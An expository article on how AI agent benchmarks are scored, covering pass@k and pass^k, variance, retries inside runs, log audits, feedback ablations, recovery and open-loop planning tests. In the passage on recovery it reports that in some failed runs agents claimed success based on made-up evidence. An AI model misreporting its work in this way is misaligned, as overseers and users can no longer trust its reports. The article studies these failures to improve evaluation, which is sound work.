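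Khanal and colleagues' evidence on consistency is weaker. Their "capability" and "reliability" rankings compare pass@1 on short tasks with pass@1 on very long ones, so the changes in rank reflect task length rather than differences between runs. They also propose a variance amplification factor, which is the variance of results on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones. It is above 2.3 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the rest, and they take a high value as a sign of capability. However, the factor seems to add little to the average pass rates, because the variance of pass/fail results with average p is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. Qwen3 32B averaged 72.7% on the shorter tasks and 48.8% on the longer ones. From these two averages alone, the formula gives a factor of 1.26, the same value as in the paper. For MiniMax M2.5 it gives 2.4, against 2.60 in the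 paper.

### How precise the figures are

Two kinds of chance affect a benchmark score. The agent might have done better or worse on the same tasks in another run, and the benchmark might have contained easier or harder tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate them with a formula for the variance of the average pass rate over M tasks with n runs each:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / n) / M

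More runs shrink only the part within tasks. More tasks shrink both.

Suppose the coin-flipper and the specialist each attempt 500 tasks once, and the evaluator wants to estimate how well each would do on tasks of this kind in general. The standard error is 2.2 points for both. With ten runs per task, it falls to 0.7 points for the coin-flipper, whose uncertainty all comes from its own randomness. It stays at 2.2 points for the specialist, because repeating a task gives the same result every time. If the evaluator cares only about these 500 tasks, the specialist's standard error is zero after a single run.

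A common mistake is to treat repeated runs as separate tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, while pooling the 400 runs gave 2.5. *SWE Atlas* appears to pool runs when calculating its intervals. It reports a margin of 3.3 points for GPT-5.4's score of 43.5%, which matches 852 independent results, but there were only 284 tasks. If the score is meant to generalize to similar tasks, the margin should be between 3.3 and 5.8 points, depending on how consistent the agent is on each task.

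When two agents are compared on the same tasks, the relevant variation is between runs, so extra runs do help. Bjarnason and colleagues used the median variation they had observed to calculate how many are needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs nine runs of the full benchmark per agent. Detecting a difference of one point takes 36. Many published improvements are about this size and rest on a single run.

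Milletarì and Kundu applied their framework to the model Qwen-3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, on about 500 tasks from five simulated businesses. Average success rose in all five, by 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. At k = 5 and k = 20, the difference in pass@k was too small to distinguish from zero, but the estimates of pass^k rose. The training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Pass@20 alone would have hidden this improvement, and the average alone could have given the impression that the model had learned to solve many new tasks. The averages also hid losses on some tasks. In banking support, the observed pass rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28.

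If an agent fails all of its runs at a task, the estimate of pass@k is zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero too, but the agent may still be able to do the task. Similarly, a perfect record doesn't prove that an agent will never fail. In settings with only one chance, it matters how many runs are needed to support a claim of very high reliability.

### When more attempts mean more guesses

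Pass@k approaches 100% as k grows on any task where the probability of success is above zero. The blind agent in the corridor of six doors has a 1 in 4,096 chance per run, so its pass@10,000 is 91%.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object to using pass@k at large k to measure what a model can solve by reasoning. One of their test sets consists of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. A program that picked one of the 30 at random would have a pass@1 of about 3% and a pass@100 of about 97%. Their 7-billion-parameter base model reached 100% with 8,192 tries.

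They propose a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ. At τ = 0.2, a task counts if the model solves it at least one time in five, and at τ = 0.8, at least four times in five. The coin-flipper has a Cover@τ of 100% for every threshold up to 0.5 and 0% above that. The specialist has 50% at every threshold above zero.

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1 all thresholds count equally, which gives pass@1. At k = 100, more than 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.05, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds. The same argument works for pass^k with weight kτ^(k−1), which is larger at high thresholds.

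In the paper's experiments, the choice of threshold changed which training method looked best. On a set of integration problems, a model trained with GRPO had the highest pass@1, at 59.7%, and one trained with PPO had 57.9%. At a threshold of τ = 0.8, the PPO model led with 55.7% to the GRPO model's 48.7%. On a harder version of the probability problems, the untrained model overtook all the trained ones on pass@k at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply once the threshold reached just 2.5%.

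The objection is strongest where there are few possible answers. An agent choosing between four buttons can easily hit the right one by chance, but a random edit to a large program will almost never pass a good set of tests. A rare success is therefore better evidence that a coding agent's model can produce a solution, though not that it will do so reliably. Dragoi and colleagues tested only small mathematics models, and Cover@τ needs more runs than agent evaluations usually include. With three runs per task, the observed success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the estimated Cover@0.8 equals pass^3 and the estimated Cover@0.2 equals pass@3.

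### One long run or many short ones

An attempt budget includes both the number of runs and the length of each run. Suppose an agent has eight hours for a task. It could make one eight-hour run, or make 16 half-hour runs and keep the best result. If each half-hour run has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 16 succeeds 81% of the time. If the task takes at least two hours of continuous work, all 16 fail. The same agent with the same total time can therefore get very different scores depending on how that time is divided into runs.

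*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. Agents could divide their total time into several runs, and the best score counted. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, which the experts also divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

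The agents of 2024 worked fast, but they gained less than people did from additional time. Dividing the extra hours into fresh runs gave agents more chances at a good result but didn't let them build on earlier work, whereas a person in the seventh hour could use what they had learned in the first six. Whether agents or experts did better in the study therefore depended on the number of hours and how the evaluators divided them. The results are out of date for current agents, but the choice of budget is still a problem for such comparisons. Scoring only the best run also assumes that someone can identify it afterwards, which is easy when a program calculates a number and hard when a reader has to judge 16 reports.

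### What a report should state

To interpret any of these scores, a reader needs to know:

- The number of tasks and n, the number of independent runs of each. Unit tests within a run don't count towards n. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, show how one submission that passes four of its ten unit tests turns into a "pass@5" of 97.6% if an evaluator makes this mistake.
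- The value of k and the estimator, with pass@1 and pass^k next to any pass@k.
- The temperature. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, in the same scaffold.
- Who or what selects the winner. If the grader does, pass@k is an upper limit on what a user could get, since a user without the grader may pick the wrong run.
- The budget for each run in time, steps and tokens, including reasoning. In *Claw-Eval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on office-type tasks was 32.3% with a low reasoning budget and 55.9% with a high one.
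- What happens to runs that break for outside reasons. Khanal and colleagues found in a trial that some models used up their free daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which raised their apparent pass@1 by up to 15%.
- The uncertainty, and whether it refers to these particular tasks or to similar tasks in general.

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k count only whether each run succeeds. An agent may fail and recover inside every run, so neither pass@1 nor pass^k measures one-shot competence, however large k is. A larger budget per run makes this worse, because an evaluator can use it to move retries from between runs to inside them. One run of 200 steps may contain more failed attempts than five runs of 40, but it is still reported as pass@1.

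## Retries inside a single run

Two agents can each solve the same task in a single run, even if one makes no mistakes and the other makes many. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares two such runs on an issue in pytest, a testing tool for Python. The scaffold Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, fixed the issue in ten steps with no failed actions. OpenCode, a different scaffold running GLM-5, took 49 steps and went through several stretches of failed commands and recovery before it fixed the issue.

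Most test protocols allow such recovery. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent up to eight turns per task in a sandbox. The sandbox runs correct tool calls and returns their output. If the agent names a tool that doesn't exist or gets the arguments wrong, the sandbox returns an error message and the run continues. The sandbox never executes calls that the agent drafts in its reasoning.

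Over 200 tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B made 7.1 calls per task without reasoning, and about 1.5 of them failed. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning made 5.5 calls per task, nearly all of them valid. But a valid call may not be useful. After further training, the 9B model made almost no invalid calls and answered 86% of the tasks, yet it matched only about 8% of the reference figures under a strict rule.

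Coding agents usually have many more turns. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,745 public logs from the SWE-bench leaderboard and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold averaged 18.7, and about 30% of them failed, which is five or six failed test runs per task. Some of these failures are harmless, because agents often reproduce the bug with a test that should fail before they edit anything.

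### Auditing a log

An evaluator can find the retries by labelling every action in the log:

- **Inspection:** the action reads the environment without changing it, such as searching files or opening a page.
- **Reversible change:** the agent could undo the action with the access it will have in actual use.
- **Irreversible change:** the agent couldn't undo it, as with a payment or a sent email.
- **Failed action:** the environment returned an error, or the action turned out to do the wrong thing.
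- **Repair:** the agent made this change because an earlier action had failed.

An action can have more than one label, since a repair is also a change and may fail. A test run that changes nothing is an inspection. If it exposes a mistake in the agent's patch, the edit that introduced the mistake counts as the failed action, rather than the test run.

Fixed rules can do much of this labelling. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) sorts the actions in coding logs into 13 types by matching text, distinguishing, for example, a clean edit, an edit that causes a syntax error and a second edit to the same file. The rules need some context, though. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) treats reading a file as exploration before the agent has edited that file and as checking afterwards. Its rules agreed with the consensus of seven annotators, five people and two language models, on 93.8%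 of 192 actions. Before labelling, the evaluator also has to decide which changes are reversible in the setting where the agent will be used.

Three measures describe the retries. The first is the share of all runs that succeed before any failure signal, meaning an observation that shows the agent something has gone wrong. The second is the number of repairs per solved task. The third is the step after which success was no longer possible, which *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls lock-in. The paper distinguishes lock-in from the decisive error, which starts the run towards failure, and from the first visible sign of that error. It identifies lock-in in hindsight, as the point after which the agent made no correct recovery, so a better agent might still have saved the run.

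Suppose an agent has to raise a product's price from €12 to €15 in a shop's database and email the new price to 40 wholesale customers. The agent passes the test if the database has the right price and every customer has received an email with it.

| Step | Action | Observation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the tables in the database | A table called "products" | Inspection |
| 2 | Sets "price" to 15 | Error: no such column | Failed action |
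| 3 | Reads the column names | A column called "unit_price" | Inspection |
| 4 | Sets "unit_price" to 15 | One row changed | Repair, reversible change, failed action |
| 5 | Emails the price in the database to the customers | 40 emails sent | Irreversible change, failed action |
| 6 | Opens one of the emails | "New price: €0.15" | Inspection |
| 7 | Sets "unit_price" to 1500 | One row changed | Repair, reversible change |
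| 8 | Sends corrected emails | 40 emails sent | Repair, irreversible change |
| 9 | Reads the row and one new email | €15.00 in both | Inspection |

The run passes, but only after three failed actions and three repairs. The first failure signal comes at step 2. Under the test's rule there is no lock-in, because the agent eventually succeeds. If the shop's rule is that no customer may receive a wrong price, the decisive error is at step 4, lock-in is at step 5 and the first visible sign is at step 6. The database stores prices in cents, and the agent could have avoided the error by reading the old price, 1200, before changing it.

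Suppose the evaluator audits 20 runs. Fourteen pass, with 28 repairs between them, and four of those 14 pass before any failure signal. Pass@1 is then 70%, the share of runs that succeed before any failure signal is 20%, and there are two repairs per solved task. Dividing by all 20 runs in both percentages lets the reader compare them directly.

### What audits have found

Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,794 runs by seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and human annotators finalized them. About 34% of the runs succeeded, but 71% of those had recovered from at least one error, so only about 10% of all runs succeeded without an observable mistake. Most of the models date from 2025, so these percentages are probably higher now, but the gap between 34% and 10% shows how much error recovery can go unreported in pass@1.

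In failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run length was 27 steps. Half the failed runs were locked into failure by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to change directory failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place and found out only at step 23. For 58% of decisive errors, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the mistake but ignored, forgot or misread it. These errors look more like failures of foresight than of skill, and more retries would have come too late for many of them.

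Agents with nearly the same pass@1 can differ in how often their actions fail. On SWE-bench Verified, Shu and colleagues found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 77.4% of tasks and Codex with GPT-5.4 solved 78.4%. The median share of failed actions was 3.3% for Claude Code and 8.0% for Codex. It was 17.6% when GPT-5.4 ran in OpenCode instead of Codex, so the scaffold accounts for part of the difference.

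Blind trial and error is very different from a few quick repairs, and seems to be much less common. Sahoo and colleagues scored 1,136 successful coding runs by comparing each with other successful runs on the same task. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Many of these were incomplete fixes that the tests failed to catch, or short runs without any checking, so the 10.7% is not the share of successes owed to retries. Only 42 runs, or 3.7% of the successes, reached a correct patch through repeated, poorly organised attempts.

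The audit has a serious weakness. An agent that never tests its work never sees a failed test, so it can look better than a careful agent that catches and fixes its own mistakes. An evaluator can correct for this by saving the environment after the agent's first complete solution and grading that copy later, without telling the agent the result. The score of the first solution then doesn't depend on how often the agent tests its work.

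### Removing the feedback

A log shows that an agent used feedback, but not whether the agent needed it. An agent that fixed its patch after a failed test might have found the mistake by rereading the code. To find out, evaluators have to run the same agent on the same tasks without the feedback.

Lin and colleagues did this with 200 SWE-bench issues, half from the Lite set and half from Verified. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In one condition, the prompt barred the agent from running tests and project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. In another, the agent could run whatever it liked. Of the three conditions in between, one set a budget of one test run, one set a budget of three, and one reminded the agent that running code has a cost. The experiment had 3,000 runs in total.

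| Agent and benchmark | No test runs | Budget of one | Budget of three | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, unrestricted testing added only 1.25 points on average. The 95% interval across all 400 pairs of runs is about −2 to +4 points, so test feedback could still help somewhat, but it can't explain most of the successes. When Lin and colleagues used software to block Claude Code's test commands on Verified, the gain from allowing tests was four points. Testing also more than doubled the number of tokens Claude Code used.

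The budget conditions are less informative than they look because the agents had to enforce the limits themselves. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code started more than six per issue on average, and Codex started about 1.2. Lin and colleagues also cite work by Peng and colleagues in which a limit on turns cut costs by 24% to 68% with little effect on success. But a limit on turns restricts reading as well as retrying, so it can't isolate the effect of feedback.

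The tests helped little because the commercial agents usually made a single edit, whether or not they could run code, and because the tests they ran often missed the faults that the official tests later caught. When an agent failed a task both with and without test access, the tests it ran had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex.

*ExecCritic* (2026) supports this explanation with a newer model. GPT-5.6 solved 81.5% of SWE-bench Verified without test feedback, 85.7% with feedback from model-written tests, and 89.7% with feedback from the benchmark's own tests. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the figures were 61.6%, 62.3% and 73.4%. Feedback from the benchmarks' own tests therefore added 8 to 12 points, but model-written tests added only 0.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Model-written tests can also lower scores, as they did for the smaller Qwen-3.5-35B,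 which scored 3.9 points lower with its own tests than with none.

The effect may also be small because the models had seen the solutions in training. Lin and colleagues compared the patches from the two conditions and found that 24% were identical for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, so word-for-word recall probably doesn't explain most successes. But a model may remember which function to change without remembering the exact patch. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these agents can fix many familiar kinds of bugs without seeing a test fail than that they could do the same in an unfamiliar codebase.

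Other experiments withhold error messages instead of tests. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) removed old error messages from the history of agents that search for documents. The failure rate for opening pages rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.6% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The agents had apparently been using the messages to avoid repeating mistakes.

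Keeping failures in the history can also slightly reduce an agent's chances of success, even when those failures have changed nothing in the environment. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of simulated household tasks when its history contained no failures, but in only 6.7% when failures made up at least 40% of the text. Most of that difference probably arises because harder tasks cause more failures. To control for difficulty, the researchers inserted failed turns while holding the environment and the remaining budget fixed. Success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than when they inserted neutral text of the same length.

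### Retries in the scaffold

Some scaffolds, such as CodeMonkeys, discard failed candidates before submitting an answer, so those retries don't appear in the log of the submitted run.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed how much a simple version of this can achieve. They took three complex agents for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems: Reflexion, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) and LDB, which debugs code that fails. All three run the example tests that come with each problem, so their final answers may follow several failures. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three baselines that use the same tests:

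- "Retry" calls the model up to five times at temperature zero until its code passes.
- "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature gradually from 0 to 0.5.
- "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the complex agents, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Since plain repetition was about as accurate, the complex agents' scores gave no clear evidence that debugging or reflection had helped.

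These results cover short functions and models from 2024 and earlier, and they don't rule out a benefit from reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI finding that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even after accounting for computing costs.

Developers sometimes publish a second, "high compute" score for a new model, for which they generate several solutions per task and use a checker to choose among them. Such a score can be legitimate if users can do the same, which depends largely on which tests the checker could run. Users could reproduce a checker that runs the project's existing tests, but not one that runs the benchmark's hidden tests. To audit such a system, an evaluator also needs the logs of the discarded solutions.

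### Recovery as a separate skill

An agent that plans well isn't necessarily good at recovering when something goes wrong. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery by making sensible plans fail. Agents had to answer 830 database questions using a library of 4,450 functions. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. When an agent called the first function it needed, it received a message from the environment that the function was unavailable and that it should try another.

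| Model | Accuracy without failures | Accuracy with the first function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Qwen did better than GPT-4o when nothing failed and slightly worse when something did. Larger versions of Qwen were generally more accurate, but failures reduced their accuracy just as much. Some of the loss came from search rather than poor recovery. In more than half of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results, and when Qwen had only three functions to choose from, it lost little accuracy. The models are old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful because the agent doesn't cause the failure.

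Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference in their logs. A visible error signal appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but the agent responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed ones took 12. In nearly a quarter of the failed runs, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem after lock-in and continued for a median of 21 more steps. In 26% of failed runs, it claimed success based on made-up evidence.

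The most obvious sign of poor recovery is a loop, in which the agent repeats an action that has already failed to help. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. An agent called Jev repeated steps in 64 of 100 tasks on the MapReader benchmark and failed 61 of those 64. In its failed runs, repeated steps made up 5,360 of 6,100 steps. Jev also repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks but solved 14 of those 44.

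Published loop rates can't be compared without knowing how each paper defines a loop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts only identical calls on three or more turns in a row, which it found in 12.4% of one model's runs. *DeLoop* (2026) also requires the repeated call to return the same observation. This seems the better rule for an audit, since calling a service again after a temporary error is often correct.

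One cause of loops is that a failed action stays in the model's context, which makes the model more likely to choose it again. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) examined this in LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. After a failure, LLaDA preferred the failed action to a better alternative, and changing the goal hardly affected this preference. The model did generate plausible alternatives among its samples. LLaDA is an unusual kind of model with 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to others.

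Recovery also depends on the scaffold. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), 13 open models responded differently to the same tool error depending on where the message appeared and whether the failed exchange stayed in the history. Evaluators comparing models on recovery should therefore present errors the same way to all of them, preferably as they would appear in actual use.

### The objection from ordinary work

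Programmers normally correct their code as they go, so an evaluation that forbids or penalizes corrections seems to understate what an agent can do.

For work in a sandbox, this objection is correct. The 8 to 12 points that GPT-5.6 gained from good test feedback reflect real, useful ability wherever such tests exist. The success rate with normal feedback should therefore remain the main score for this kind of work. The audit supplements that score by showing whether the agent would still have succeeded if some of its mistakes had been permanent.

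An evaluator can use the labels to score the same run for different settings. In the price example, the error at step 2 is harmless in every setting because the database rejected the command. The wrong price at step 4 would have been harmless if the agent had checked it before doing anything else. The emails at step 5 are a failure in any setting with real customers. An evaluator can treat the first two as ordinary corrections and end the run at the third, which is fairer than ending it at the first error of any kind.

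Rescoring old logs still has a limit, because the agent chose its actions under the lenient rules. If it had known it couldn't take the emails back, it might have opened a draft first. When Lin and colleagues stopped Claude Code from running tests, it also changed how it worked, and the share of its runs with a single edit rose from 54% to 66%. The rescored result may therefore be too low for an agent that becomes more careful when mistakes are permanent. Finding out whether a particular agent does this requires new runs in which it knows the stricter rules from the start.

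## Testing plans and predictions made before any feedback

The strictest rule an evaluator can set is to give the agent no feedback. The agent writes an open-loop plan, a full sequence of actions fixed before it sees any result, and a program checks whether those actions would reach the goal. The agent can't retry, because it never learns that something went wrong, but it can still reason for as long as its token budget allows.

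These tests come from automated planning, a branch of AI that deals with problems whose rules are stated exactly. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description lists the objects, the facts that can hold about them and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

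### Checking a plan for four blocks

The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It has four actions:

- Pick up a block from the table. The hand must be empty, and nothing may be on top of the block.
- Put the held block down on the table.
- Unstack a block from the one beneath it. Again, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on top.
- Stack the held block on another block that has nothing on top.

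Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give a problem with four blocks. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps. A checker such as VAL, the standard program for this purpose, goes through them one at a time, confirming the preconditions and then updating the state:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
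|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange with nothing on top, and the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow |
| 2 | Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Orange is on the table with nothing on top, and the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, and red has nothing on top | Orange is on red, and the hand is empty |

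The final state contains the goal, so the plan passes. A plan that started by picking up orange would fail at once, because yellow is on top of it. In an ordinary run, the agent would get an error message, move yellow out of the way and carry on.

The checker accepts any plan that works. GPT-4's six-step plan for this problem passed, even though two of the steps moved red to the table for no reason.

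An agent is very unlikely to pass by luck. With four blocks there are 32 conceivable actions (four ways to pick up, four to put down, 12 to stack and 12 to unstack), so an agent choosing at random would write the shortest plan about once in a million attempts. Memorization is a more serious concern, because Blocksworld has been a textbook example for decades and its solutions appear throughout the training data.

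### From "can't plan" to level with the planners

GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which built the benchmark, argued that language models can't plan on their own. The group thinks the models retrieve something similar from their training text instead of working out what each action does.

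The best evidence for this view came from versions of PlanBench that replace the names of actions, objects and facts with misleading words or random strings. The rules stay the same, so a classical planner (a search program written for such problems) does equally well on the original and altered versions. GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3%, and it reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back.

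Kambhampati's group recommended pairing a language model with a checker that rejects bad plans until the model produces a good one. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) cites a success rate of 82% for such a pair on some of the Blocksworld problems. That score measures the model and the checker together, and the method works only if someone has already written down the rules.

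The same paper tested OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to reason at length, within a week or so of its release. The table compares o1-preview's Blocksworld results with those of earlier and later models. The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a harder set of 45 problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025).

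| Model | Blocks per problem | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3–5 | 34.3% | 4.3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3–5 | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 3–5 | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| o1-preview | 6–20 | 23.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 5–477 | 46.7% | – | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5–477 | 75.6% | – | 68.9% |

O1-preview solved nearly all the small problems, but its score collapsed on larger ones, and the disguises still reduced its successes by about half or more. It also had trouble recognising unsolvable problems. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model correctly identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. This is a serious weakness when an agent has only one attempt, because it should not start an impossible task.

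A year later the picture was very different. The paper by Corrêa and colleagues first appeared as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, and its current version adds newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each solved:

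| Solver | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the competition, so they are hard planners to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only one attempt per problem, so its lead of 11 problems could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, which gives some idea of how much results from single attempts vary. Still, the claim that language models can't plan is no longer true of frontier models, at least when the prompt states all the rules. The models use far more computing power than the planners, though, which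 often need only seconds on one processor.

### How much the disguise rules out

Replacing the word "block" with a random string leaves the structure of the problem unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the disguised problem in its reasoning, for example Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from its grid. This happened consistently in four of the eight domains and never in the other four.

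With the problems disguised, the model solved seven fewer in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141). If its score depended mainly on recognition, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. Training on similar problems may still have taught it useful general methods, but recalling these particular domains doesn't explain its score.

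A drop in performance on disguised problems doesn't prove that the earlier successes came from memory, because meaningless strings are also harder to keep track of. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may have caused some of the failures.

### Long plans can need little foresight

GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, for a problem about an elevator. Plans this long don't necessarily require looking far ahead. For example, any Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often used this method, which takes at most four actions per block.

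Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested models on increasingly large Blocksworld problems. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some problems with over 100 goal blocks, each in a different tower. When the researchers restated the problems as abstract graphs, the model began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. It used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was, which suggests it worked through the moves one by one.

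The paper's description of the model's plans as near-perfectly optimal seems too strong. It reports that Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this series and found the shortest plan for only 21%. When each tower held two goal blocks instead of one, the success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. Valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long, apparently because the model fell back on a safe but inefficient routine.

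The results by domain are more informative than the total for settings where mistakes are permanent. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where the agent can't walk back for a tool it missed but can succeed by picking up every tool on the way. The model seems to do well when a simple routine avoids the dead ends and less well when it has to search for a safe path.

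Smaller models are much further behind. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tested four older open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They solved 0% to 40% of Blocksworld problems and no problems in Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane.

Planning from pictures also requires an agent to recognize what they show. On *Plan-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0% on multi-step planning and 56.4% on spatial questions. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a third, similarly named benchmark, agents find and call tools over many turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% accuracy there using about 20 turns per task, so this isn't an open-loop score.

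### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

An agent that writes a 500-step plan has to choose the right actions and keep track of the state at every step. One tracking error makes the plan invalid, even if the strategy was right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested state tracking alone by supplying the plan.

Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The plan was a list of words, and the model had to look up each one and keep a running total. If "river" is −40 and "stone" is 8, the total after those two words is −32. The task requires no decisions and no information beyond the prompt, so any error must come from executing the steps.

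Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but by the 15th turn fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

In practice, accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, perhaps because they worked out each turn without looking back at their old answers.

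The researchers also measured the longest list each frontier model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are now old, but their results show that a large lead in execution does not always come with a similar lead in planning. GPT-5 could execute 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues it solved only 27% more problems overall and fewer in Blocksworld (21 to Gemini's 28).

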